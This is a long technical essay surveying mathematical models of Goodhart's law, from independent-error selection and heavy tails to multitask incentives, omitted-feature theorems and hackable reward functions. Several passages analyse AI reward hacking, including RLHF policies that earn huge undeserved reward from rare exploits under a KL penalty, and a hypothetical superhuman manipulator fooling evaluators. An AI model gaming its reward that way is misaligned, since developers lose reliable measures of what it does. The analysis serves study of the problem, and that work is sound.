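Even the corrected limits don't apply generally, because they depend on the uniform goal and the power-law error. With normal distributions and a correlation of 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb allows keeping as little as one option in 50 billion before the correlation becomes small, and the goal continues to rise under even stricter selection. In one of their examples with two power laws, ε is 1/256, but the harmful range begins only when about one option in four million is kept. A dean who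 knows only that paper counts and research value have a correlation of 0.9 can't tell which of these cases applies.

### The recommender simulation

El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger with a simulated recommender system. Each item of content is a number, and the user's original preference is 0.2. In each of 100 rounds, the algorithm shows an item, the user asks for a higher or lower number, and the algorithm adjusts by a step whose size depends on a setting ω. The user's preference drifts towards what she has already seen. The goal is her satisfaction given the real drift, and the proxy is her satisfaction calculated with a weaker drift, because the designers underestimate it.

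The simulation drew 100,000 values of ω. The proxy and the goal had a fairly high correlation of 0.8, but the setting that maximized the proxy achieved a goal value of only 986, less than 2% of the 56,539 achieved by the best setting for the goal.

The size of this shortfall depends heavily on the scoring rule. A round scores 100,000 points if the item exactly matches the user's current preference, but only about 100 if it misses by 0.1, so a single near-perfect round could account for most of the 56,539. The paper doesn't give the average goal for a random ω, so readers can't tell whether choosing ω by the proxy did net harm relative to that baseline. The error is also not independent of the goal here, since ω determines both. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the example isn't compelling evidence about practice.

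### When is the effect "catastrophic"?

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa ask what happens in the limit of extreme pressure for general classes of distribution. They use the same model of selection with an independent error and prove, in outline, two results:

1. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average goal among the survivors tends to the average over all options.
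2. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal among the survivors grows without limit.

The heavy tail in the first result has to be *subexponential*, meaning that when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. Log-normal distributions and power laws qualify. For such an error, P(X ≥ t − g) / P(X ≥ t) tends to 1 for every fixed goal value g, so options with ordinary goal values become about equally likely to pass the threshold as t grows. The condition on the goal's tail is needed because a few options pass with goal values around t, and these raise the average by roughly t × P(G ≥ t) / P(X ≥ t). The factor of t is why the goal's tail must be lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor.

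Thomas and Kwa explain the difference by the most likely way to reach a high total. With normal distributions, fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it, so a very high M usually combines a fairly high goal with a fairly high error. With heavy tails, each further unit reduces the probability by a smaller proportion, and a very high M comes almost entirely from either the goal or the error, whichever has the heavier tail.

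Thomas and Kwa call the first result "catastrophic Goodhart". One reader objected that ending up where one would have been without optimising "isn't very bad", and that a company might take the theorem as reassurance. Their side replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network that learns a second task becomes no better than chance at the first, and that a random result could be terrible if the options are the plans of a very capable AI system. Both points are fair, but "useless" would describe the result better, because the theorem doesn't show how good or bad a random option is.

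### A penalty for straying from the base model

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They fit a reward model to people's judgements of sample answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward is the proxy M, and the goal G is what people actually want. To keep the language model away from unusual answers, where the reward model's errors may be large, they subtract a penalty:

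average reward − β × KL divergence from the base model

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far the new distribution of answers P has moved from the old distribution Q. The divergence is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all answers x.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty can fail completely if the error has a heavy tail. For any average reward, however high, and any limit on divergence, however small, some policy achieves that reward within that limit. The proof scales up the total probability of all outcomes beyond a high level t to c/t, for some constant c. The average reward then rises by at least about c, whatever t is. The divergence is about (c/t) × log(1/P(X > t)). For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t increases.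 The following table uses c = 10.

| Chance that the error exceeds x | Level t | New probability beyond t | Rise in average error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x² | 1,000 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.08 |
| 1/x² | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 20 | 0.00015 |
| e^(−x) | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 9.9 |
| e^(−x) | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10 | 10.0 |

In the second row, the language model behaves as before except for one answer in 100,000, which receives an enormous and undeserved reward. This raises the average reward by 20 with almost no penalty, but the answers as a whole are no better. With an exponential tail, the penalty for raising the average this way is the same for a reward of one million as for a reward of one thousand.

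If the goal and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets the goal rise without limit. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured mostly appeared to have light tails.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case the goal might still improve. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value. They argue that once the reward is large, a model that makes its rare exploits more extreme loses less reward if it keeps to that value by giving worse ordinary answers than if it does so by exploiting less often.

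Capping the reward would prevent the problem, but it can create another when the goal itself has a heavy tail. For example, a share-trading program with clipped rewards gets no extra reward for huge gains and no extra penalty for huge losses.

Another solution is to change the penalty. Kwa reports, in the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, that a 2025 paper by Cassidy Laidlaw proved a limit on the error using the *chi-squared divergence*, the average of (P/Q − 1)² under the old distribution. The basic reason is that, by a standard inequality, the average error can rise by at most its original standard deviation times the square root of this divergence. The limit is useful whenever that standard deviation is finite, as it is for many heavy-tailed errors. Kwa adds that the penalty is restrictive in practice because the new policy can't make any outcome vastly more likely than it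 was, so the method will probably help only if the base model is already capable.

### Why an independent error cannot do net harm

If the error is independent of the goal, selecting options whose proxy value is at least some threshold t never makes the average goal value lower than that of a random pick, however heavy the error's tail. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves the proof as an exercise. An option with goal value g passes the threshold if its error is at least t − g. A higher g lowers the error required, and independence means the error has the same distribution at every g. Options with higher goal values are therefore at least as likely to pass, so selection cannot lower the average.

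Now pick two options at random, worth g₁ and g₂. The one with the higher value has at least as high a chance of passing, so

(g₁ − g₂) × (p(g₁) − p(g₂)) ≥ 0

The average of this product over all pairs is twice the covariance of G and p(G), which therefore cannot be negative. The average goal among the survivors weights each option by its chance of passing:

E[G | M ≥ t] = E[G × p(G)] / E[p(G)] = E[G] + Cov(G, p(G)) / E[p(G)] ≥ E[G]

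In the two-valued example with the 1/x² tail and t = 10, good options pass with probability 1/81 and worthless ones with probability 1/100. Good options are only slightly more likely to pass, but they can never be less likely to pass than worthless ones.

These models can therefore show decoupling, shortfall and reversal, but not net harm compared with a random pick. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang write that a negative correlation makes further optimisation harmful, the harm is relative to milder optimisation. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the threshold from 2 to 10 lowers the average goal from 0.80 to 0.55. That is a real loss if the threshold was already 2, but the result is still slightly better than a random pick.

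This excludes one of the clear cases of Goodhart's law. In the cobra story, the bounty left more cobras than there would have been with no policy, and an independent error added to a fixed set of options doesn't explain why the bounty led to policies worse than a random one. The model also doesn't cover the British banks of 1971, which changed the relationship between money and spending. It works much better for a coach who selects players by a noisy test, or an employer who chooses from a very long list of applicants, a few of whom have wildly inflated references.

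### Dropping independence

If the error X need not be independent of the goal G, then M = G + X is true of any two quantities M and G, since X is M − G. The model's only content is then its assumption about how the error depends on the goal.

Independence between the error M − G and the goal G is a strong assumption, because it implies that the covariance of M and G equals the variance of G. The proxy M must therefore contain the whole goal, plus noise. If M were shoe size and G were programming skill, and the two were unrelated, the error would fall on average by one unit for each extra unit of skill. A test with a maximum score also violates independence, because the further a pupil's skill exceeds what the test can measure, the more the test understates it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang speculate that such dependence is common, because if the proxy has no extreme values but the goal does, the largest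 positive errors occur for the options with the worst goal values.

Net harm is easy to produce once the error depends on the goal. The earlier answer to Garrabrant's challenge did so with an error of ±20 for bad options and ±10 for good ones. A solution to another exercise in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses goal values that are symmetric around zero, where the probability of a value more than d from zero is e^(−d). Options worth zero or more have no error. An option with a negative value v has an error of either v² − v or −(v² − v), with equal probability, so the proxy is right on average at every goal value. But half of the options worth −10 have a proxy value of 100. Good options must be worth at least 100 to score as highly, and these are more than 10³⁸ times rarer. Among options that score at least 100, the average goal value is about −11, and it falls without limit as the threshold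 rises.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this can happen even if the error has the same variance at every goal value. In their worst case, the goal is never positive and averages −1, and the error has a power-law tail that is slightly heavier for worse options. As the threshold rises, the survivors increasingly come from the goal values where the error's tail is heaviest, and their average goal tends to minus infinity, but extremely slowly. For a threshold t that is large compared with the typical error σ, the survivors' goal values lie around 1 − √(ln(t/σ)). Reaching −9 would take a threshold about 10⁴³ times the typical error, which no real search would get anywhere near.

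Dependence between the goal and the error can also weaken selection by making the proxy more accurate. Kwa and colleagues take a normally distributed goal with mean 0 and variance 1. If the error is independent and normal with variance 4, the average goal of the selected options grows without limit as the selection threshold rises. If the error is instead zero for every option whose goal value is above 1 or below −1, that average tends to 1, not to 0 as they state. The best options lose the positive errors that had helped them reach the threshold, while mediocre options can still reach it through large errors, and those with goal values near 1 need the smallest errors to do so. Selection still does better than a random pick, but its gain is now limited.

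Majka and El-Mhamdi made dependence the subject of their 2025 paper. They conclude that if goal and error both have light tails, dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect, while with a heavy-tailed error they exhibit a dependent case in which over-optimisation occurs. The first conclusion is easy to check when goal and error are jointly normal, which means that every weighted sum of the two is normal. With means of zero,

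E[G | M = m] = m × Cov(G, M) / Var(M)

This is a straight line, so the average goal either rises throughout or falls throughout. It falls if, for example, the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5. Then Cov(G, M) = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and Var(M) = 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, so each extra point of M lowers the average goal by a quarter of a point. But the correlation between proxy and goal was −0.35 from the start, and anyone who had checked it would have rejected the proxy. The example therefore doesn't show a good measure ceasing to be one.

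The conclusion doesn't extend to every light-tailed error. Errors of ±20 and ±10 are bounded, so their tails are as light as possible, yet they still produced net harm with a proxy that was initially positively correlated with the goal. Jointly normal variables avoid this harm because the spread of the error is the same at every goal value.

The labels "weak" and "strong" refer to the correlation in the first paper and to the goal itself in the second.

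| Case | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal goal and error | weak | benign |
| Uniform goal, exponential error | weak | weak |
| Uniform goal, power-law error | strong | weak |
| Goal tends to minus infinity | infinite | strong |

Majka and El-Mhamdi also write their basic equation in two ways, so readers have to check which version a given result uses. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which builds on both papers, mistakenly describes the weak regime as one where the correlation tends to zero from above "and optimization becomes useless". Independent normal variables, the "benign" case, are a counterexample.

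### Kosoy's criticism

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, reviewed *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* and praised it for using actual mathematics, but found it implausible that the error would be independent of the goal. She argued that people choose a proxy because it works in ordinary circumstances, and the worry is that it behaves differently in others. Smiles on human-looking faces usually indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world with far more lifelike dolls than humans. An expert can usually judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one written by a superhuman manipulator. She didn't expect such failures to resemble independent noise. She also suggested a more realistic optimiser, which would learn an approximation to the proxy and optimise that, possibly adding a second error.

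Thomas and Kwa had already conceded that ambitious plans probably vary more in value and are harder to evaluate, although some excellent plans, such as formal proofs, are easy to check. Thomas hoped for a theorem with a weaker condition, for instance that the error has a light tail at each goal value. The example in which the goal stops at 1 shows that this condition is too weak to guarantee unlimited improvement, even for a proxy that is right on average at every goal value.

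Later work partly answers the criticism. The theorem about the KL penalty and heavy tails doesn't need independence, and by Kwa's account neither does Laidlaw's limit, which assumes only a minimum correlation between proxy and goal under the base policy. Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop independence. But these results either hold for any dependence or assume a particular one, and none derives the dependence from a description of how a proxy fails in unfamiliar circumstances. To predict what would happen with Kosoy's manipulative proposals, we would need to know how common they are among the highest-rated proposals and how bad they are.

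## Models in which the proxy leaves out part of what matters

Kosoy wanted the error to follow from a description of how proxies fail. One way they fail is by counting only some of the things that matter. If the goal is x + y and the proxy is x, the error M − G is −y. Someone who takes resources away from y to raise x therefore increases both the proxy and the error. Economists studied this problem before AI researchers did, mainly in employees who neglect the parts of their job that don't affect their pay.

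### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 essay, describes an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting complaints and returned cheques. Customers complained when the company paid too little but often kept quiet when it paid too much, so new employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The annual pay rise was 5% for outstanding staff and 4% for nearly everyone else, but anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost all of it. Employees therefore gained one percentage point for excellent work and at least four for attendance, and the company got attendance rather than the performance it hoped for.

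Some of Kerr's evidence is weaker than it looks. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for finding a person incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. Of the 598 cases begun and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. But Kerr gives no figure for courts that pay the same fee either way, so the effect of the fee difference is unknown.

He blames such schemes partly on managers' fascination with simple, quantifiable standards, and partly on hypocrisy, since some organisations may secretly want the behaviour they reward. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, defend many of these organisations, arguing that an organisation often has to serve two contradictory goals and that it can be wise to reward one while hoping for the other. If an employer wants both A and B, a modeller who sets the goal G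 equal to B will count as a failure something the employer would not.

### When a bonus is worse than no bonus

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when an employer should not pay for performance at all. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, but opponents thought teachers would neglect their pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and preferred a fixed salary.

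In the main version of the model, a worker divides his effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. The worker is happy to work up to a certain amount, and beyond that he dislikes each extra hour more than the last. How he feels about the work depends only on his total effort, not on how he divides it. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance.

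One application is a builder who renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his attention to detail. Suppose he spends t₁ hours a day on detail and t₂ hours on speed, and the job is worth 10√(t₁t₂) to her. He likes an eight-hour day, and a day of T hours costs him (T − 8)²/2. (The numbers are invented.)

- With a fixed fee, he works eight hours and doesn't mind how he divides them. She asks for four hours on each task, and the job is worth 40.
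- With a bonus of 2 for each hour's worth of speed, he spends all his time on speed, because attention to detail earns nothing. He lengthens his day until another hour would cost him as much as it pays, which happens at ten hours. The job is worth 10√(0 × 10) = 0.

Measured performance rises from 4 to 10 and the builder works longer, but the homeowner gets nothing of value, which is a net harm compared with a fixed fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed fee is the best linear contract whenever the job is worthless without the unmeasured task.

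In this version even a tiny bonus ruins the job, because under a fixed fee the builder has no preference between the tasks and any bonus tips the balance completely. Their more general formula is less extreme. Let v₁ be the value of another hour of measured work, v₂ the value of another hour of unmeasured work, and d the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus is

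v₁ − d × v₂

Suppose an hour spent on basic skills is worth 6 and an hour spent on creative thinking is worth 8. If teaching basic skills displaces nothing, the best bonus is 6. If each extra hour displaces half an hour of creative thinking, the best bonus falls to 2, and if it displaces three quarters of an hour, the best bonus is zero. If test scores are noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, positive bonuses should be smaller still.

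The harm depends on the teacher being willing to teach some creative thinking without extra pay. If she taught nothing without it, a bonus for basic skills would have no creative teaching to displace. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest separating the tasks, a remedy that few discussions of Goodhart's law mention. An employer can give one worker the measurable tasks and a strong bonus, and give another worker the remaining tasks and a fixed wage.

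*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) describes performance measures by two parameters. Risk is how much a measure depends on luck. Distortion is how far the mix of effort it rewards differs from the mix that serves the goal. A small calculation shows why distortion is a separate problem. Suppose effort a on one task and effort b on another produce a value of 3a + 4b and cost the worker (a² + b²)/2. The measures below contain no noise, and the employer sets the best possible bonus for each.

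| Measure (M) | Value minus cost of effort |
|---|---|
| 3a + 4b | 12.5 |
| 4a + 3b | 11.5 |
| a | 4.5 |
| 4a − 3b | 0 |

Collecting more data would not improve any of these results. The third measure omits task b completely, yet using it is better than paying no bonus, which yields 0, because in this model effort on one task doesn't make the other harder. Omitting a task causes only a shortfall unless the counted and omitted tasks also compete for something, in which case it can cause net harm.

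### Why maximising the proxy minimises everything it omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a state of the world as a list of features, such as the amounts of happiness and beauty, which all draw on the same limited resources. The goal G rises with every feature. The proxy M depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. A cost function gives the resources a state requires. It also rises with every feature, and a state is feasible if its cost is at most zero. Each feature has a lower limit. All three functions are continuous, meaning that small changes in the features produce only small changes in their values.

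The basic theorem says that if an affordable state maximises M, every omitted feature is at its lower limit. The proof, which Neth spells out in full, supposes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose a state maximises M although some omitted feature, say beauty, is above its lower limit.
2. Reduce beauty slightly, without going below the limit. M stays the same because it ignores beauty, but the cost falls, so some resources are now unused.
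3. Because the cost function is continuous, these resources pay for a small increase in a counted feature, say happiness.
4. M rises with happiness, so the new state has a higher M than the first. The first state therefore did not maximise M.

The proof doesn't use G, so it applies equally to a proxy unrelated to the goal, and it doesn't establish that the final state is bad.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the goal is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention, the model caps the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, and then shifts attention evenly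 from the second pair to the first.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy (M) | Goal (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

This path shows reversal, shortfall and net harm. When the proxy has reached 99% of its maximum, the goal is exactly where it started, so all the net harm comes from the last 1%.

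### The compactness condition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the final state is certain to be bad. For every number u, the set of states that are worth at least u and whose cost is at most zero, ignoring the lower limits, must be *compact*. A set of points is compact if it includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Roughly, this means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or reach states worth less than u.

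They prove that this condition is equivalent to the following guarantee. For any level u, however low, and any proxy that omits a feature, maximising the proxy brings the goal down to u or below, provided that the omitted feature's lower limit is low enough. The proof that the condition implies the guarantee starts from the state with the highest M among the feasible states worth at least u, which exists by compactness. Reducing an omitted feature from there frees resources to increase a counted one, as in the previous proof. The new state has a higher M than any feasible state worth at least u, so maximising M must lead to a state worth less than u.

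In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, for example, lowering the limit on beauty from 0 to −10 lets the proxy rise only from 4.25 to 4.32, but the goal falls from 4.25 to about −5.7.

The guarantee doesn't cover the recommender system, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that it does. Their theorem assumes that reducing a feature always frees resources, but here attention use depends on the square of each feature, which rises again below zero. A system that pushed diversity to −3 would use as much attention as one that kept it at 3. The proxy is therefore highest when diversity and well-being are zero, so the goal ends at 14.14 even if the lower limits are far below zero. Whether that is a net harm depends on the starting point. A system that began with no revenue or engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being would have started at 14, so maximising the proxy would have helped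 slightly.

### Too weak and too strong

Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. He gives one case where the condition holds but the proxy doesn't fail, and another where the proxy fails even though the condition doesn't hold.

Compactness is too weak because it can hold when optimising the proxy does no damage. The guarantee applies only if the lower limits are low enough, which they may not be. One of Neth's examples, which he uses for a related point, shows this. Features x and y can't go below zero, and 2^(x+3) + 2^y can be at most 20. The goal is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The condition holds, but maximising the proxy gives x = 0 and y ≈ 3.58, which is also the best attainable state for the goal. Raising x uses up so much of the limit of 20, and adds so little to the goal, that neglecting x completely is the right decision.

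The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every goal with a lower bound, meaning a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose G is 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))) instead of x + y. G now lies between 0 and 1 but ranks all states in the same order, so an optimiser that maximises only happiness ends in the same state and makes the same mistake. Yet compactness fails, because the set of feasible states worth at least 0 now includes every feasible state, and so extends forever in the direction of less happiness and less beauty.

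The theorem is correct. Compactness is the right condition for the claim that the goal can fall *without limit*, and a goal with a lower bound can't do that. But this claim is stronger than the informal one, because few people who worry about a bad performance measure mean that things could get infinitely bad.

Neth proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every affordable state that is best for the goal, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
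- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum in the status quo, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the status quo.

Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum. Minimal Balance therefore implies shortfall, and Actual Balance implies net harm compared with the status quo. Actual Balance also implies Minimal Balance, because a best state is at least as good as the status quo and so can't have the feature in question at its minimum.

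| Condition | What follows for someone who maximises the proxy | Changes to G's scale that never affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | The goal falls below any given level if an omitted feature's lower limit is low enough | A new unit or zero point |
| Minimal Balance | Shortfall | Any change that keeps the same states best |
| Actual Balance | Net harm compared with the status quo | Any change that keeps the order of all states |

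The last column matters because a condition that survives more changes depends on less of the information in the numbers. A dean who can say which of two plans is better, but not by how much, can still ask whether Actual Balance holds. She only needs to know what the best plans look like to use Minimal Balance.

Actual Balance is stronger than necessary to show that maximising the proxy does net harm. In the recommender example, the status quo is worth 16. If well-being falls to zero but the other three features are 5.77 each, the goal is 17.3, which is better than the status quo. The same is true of diversity, so neither omitted feature satisfies the condition. Maximising the proxy still does net harm, because it drives both features to zero. It would be enough to require that every feasible state with all the omitted features at their minimum is worse than the status quo. This weaker condition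 is also closer to Neth's own informal explanation.

The balance conditions come close to assuming their conclusion. Once we know that maximising the proxy will reduce research quality to its minimum, saying that minimal quality is worse than the status quo is only one step from saying that the target does harm. But the conditions are useful because they let us replace the hard question of whether a target will do harm with one that is easier to answer. A dean can probably say whether any number of papers would make up for research of the lowest possible quality.

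All of these results describe the end of the process, and Neth stresses that they imply nothing about how soon the goal drops below the status quo. This may happen at once or, as in the recommender example, only when the proxy is almost at its maximum, so a department that stops earlier may avoid it. The model also has no uncertainty and no other agents who react to the proxy.

The proof also makes the strong assumption that the optimiser can reduce each omitted feature separately and use the freed resources to increase a counted one. In practice, features often depend on each other. If a researcher stops checking her results, journals may soon reject her papers, so her publication count falls along with the quality of her work. More able optimisers may be better at keeping the count up while quality falls, for instance by writing papers that look careful but aren't.

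### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. If the optimiser must keep the omitted features constant, any gain in a suitable proxy is also a gain in the goal. Alternatively, people can update the proxy as the world changes. To choose the features it should count, they define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the value of a small increase divided by its cost:

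sensitivity = (∂G/∂sᵢ) / (∂cost/∂sᵢ)

In the recommender example, the sensitivity to a feature is 1/(2sᵢ), where sᵢ is the amount of that feature. At the start, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose the right proxy for that moment. When all four amounts reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and no further gain is possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that the two remedies together lead to the best state, under compactness and some conditions on the shapes of the goal and the cost. At each step, the proxy counts only the most and least sensitive features, and the optimiser leaves the rest unchanged.

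Neth objects that this procedure requires people to know the sensitivity of every feature, when they use proxies because they can't measure everything. Someone with that knowledge would hardly need a proxy. Neth prefers the simpler rule of stopping when the goal starts to fall and then looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, though even that can be hard to tell because damage may appear late or have another cause.

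### Why the proxy looked good

In his answer to Garrabrant's challenge, Wentworth uses the story of the Soviet nail factory to explain why a measure was good before it became a target. He draws the factory as a network of causes. The number of machines affects the number of nails, while the shape of the mould affects both their number and their size. The number, size and strength of the nails together determine the output's value.

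The number of nails would be a *bottleneck* if every path from the manager's decisions to the value of the output passed through it. Buying machines affects value only through the number of nails, but the choice of mould also affects value through their size. A manager who chooses the mould to maximize the number of nails will therefore choose a tiny one.

This isn't enough for harm. If the factory started with a random mould, the nails would be as likely to be too big as too small, and a smaller mould might improve both number and size. Wentworth therefore adds an assumption about the starting point. When a change improves one thing and harms nothing, people usually agree to make it, so he expects most real systems to have made the easy improvements already. They are then at a *Pareto optimum*, where nobody can improve one feature without making another worse. (He says that raising the proxy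 from there must harm *all* the other features. In fact it must harm at least one.)

A numerical example shows how people come to trust the proxy. Let n be the number of nails and q their quality. The factory can achieve any combination with n² + q² ≤ 100, and the output is worth n + q.

- A wasteful factory has 3 of each, worth 6. Better maintenance raises both to 6, and the value doubles to 12. Here the number of nails is an excellent sign of progress.
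- A perfectionist factory has 2.8 of number and 9.6 of quality, worth 12.4, and no slack left. Pressure for more nails first raises the value to 14.1, when both features are about 7.1. With further pressure, the value falls to 10, when the factory makes 10 of number and no quality at all.

If we choose factories evenly from all the possible combinations, the correlation between n and the value is 0.59. An economist studying these factories could reasonably recommend the number of nails as a measure. Most of the factories in her data would have slack, so they could make more nails without making worse ones. A target for the number of nails would then push factories towards the edge, where the trade-off between number and quality is unavoidable.

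Wentworth's model can explain net harm in a way the independent-error models can't, because it starts from a status quo that is already better than most possible states, so there is more to lose. Selection by a proxy with independent error can't do worse than a random pick. The weak point of Wentworth's model is its assumption that organisations have used up the easy improvements. He gives a plausible reason for this but no data, and Kerr's insurance company seems to have had plenty of slack. New technology can also create slack, after which number and quality may rise together for a while.

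Among the agreed cases, models with omitted features produce the nail factory's failure and explain why the number of nails is still a safe measure to use when buying machines. They also allow the vaccination programme to succeed, though only because one of their assumptions fails. Smallpox cases can't go below zero, so once they reach it the proxy stops rising and the programme has no reason to take resources from other parts of medicine. The models don't explain the failure of £M3. Depositors who redeposited a loan had found a way to raise the measure without the spending that used to accompany it, and they gave up no other feature that the Bank valued.

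### Is neglect inevitable?

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the economists' model to AI systems. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Wang and Huang say their result follows from minimal axioms and holds for any training method and any evaluation system.

In their model, an AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among N qualities of its output, such as accuracy and clarity. More effort improves a quality, with diminishing returns. Quality i is worth wᵢ to the developers, while the evaluation covers only K of the N qualities and gives quality i a weight of rᵢ. The system behaves as if it gave each quality the following weight, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the influence of the evaluation on its behaviour:

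- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers the quality
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't

They prove that the system never puts more effort into an uncovered quality than would be best for the developers, and puts in strictly less if every quality gets some effort. This is because the evaluation adds weight to every covered quality but to none of the others, and total effort is fixed, so effort shifts away from the uncovered qualities.

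A proof that some distortion always occurs doesn't show that it is large. For example, suppose there are two qualities, each worth 1 per unit, the level of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1. The best division is half and half, for a total value of 1.41. If the evaluation covers only the first quality, with a weight of 1, and λ is 0.5, the system's weights are 1 and 0.5. It spends 80% of its effort on the first quality and only 20% on the second, but the total value is 1.34, which is only 5% below the best.

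The result is also less general than Wang and Huang suggest. Their axiom about evaluation requires only that it report fewer numbers than there are qualities, but a single number can combine all the qualities. If the score in the example were the sum of the two qualities, K would be 1 and N would be 2, as the axiom requires, yet the system would divide its effort equally and nothing would go wrong. They reply to a similar objection that a single score controls only one direction of improvement, but that does no harm if it is the direction the developers want. The neglect comes from the further assumption that some qualities don't affect the score at all. This assumption is often realistic, but it doesn't follow from finite evaluation.

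The model's baseline is also unusual, because the system would divide its effort perfectly if the evaluation had no influence (λ = 0). Since total effort is fixed, evaluation can only do harm. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, by contrast, a bonus can also make people work harder.

Wang and Huang propose a *distortion index* to predict which qualities a system will neglect. The index is the system's weight for a quality divided by the quality's true value. They say that if a covered quality has an index below 1, the system puts too little effort into it. This overlooks that the other weights change too. If the evaluation in the example gives the first quality a weight of 0.8 instead of 1, its index is 0.9. But the index of the second quality is 0.5, so the system still spends 76% of its effort on the first, when 50% would be best. They also claim that, if all qualities respond to effort in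 the same way, those with a higher index get more effort. Even then, this is guaranteed only if the qualities are equally valuable. Comparing the indices of different qualities is more useful than comparing an index with 1.

A second theorem concerns AI systems that use tools such as search engines and code interpreters. The number of ways tools can interact grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities to check and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Developers who can check five qualities per tool would cover at most 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 10% with 100. This part of the argument is sound as long as spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs.

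Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking must get worse without limit as coverage falls, but this doesn't follow from their model, because the damage also depends on how strongly the evaluation rewards what it covers. Suppose there are 100 equally valuable qualities instead of two, and the evaluation still covers only one of them, with a weight of 1. Coverage falls from 50% to 1%, but the loss falls from 5% to 0.5%, because the evaluation now distorts a much smaller part of the work. If the weight of the covered quality rises to 100, so that it counts for as much as all the qualities together, the loss is 80%.

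## Models that compare two reward functions

The models with omitted features assume a particular flaw in the proxy. Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied a more general case, in which the goal and the proxy can be any two reward functions. They have asked when a policy can improve according to one function while getting worse according to the other.

### Policies as points

In *reinforcement learning*, a program takes actions in a series of states and receives a numerical reward after each action. A *reward function* assigns a reward to every state and action pair. Designers train the program on a proxy M because they can't write down the goal G exactly. M and G are both reward functions, so each gives every policy an expected return.

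Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the goal gives one point for each room cleaned. If the robot cleans the attic with probability a, the bedroom with probability b and the kitchen with probability k, its expected return is a + b + k. The same kind of sum works for any policy:

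expected return = sum over all states and actions of (reward × expected number of visits)

A policy visits a state-action pair each time it takes that action in that state, and later visits usually count for less. The return is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that pair. If we treat a policy's visit counts as the coordinates of a point, a reward function therefore ranks policies by how far their points lie in one particular direction.

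### Hackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues call G and M *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

M(π′) > M(π) and G(π′) < G(π)

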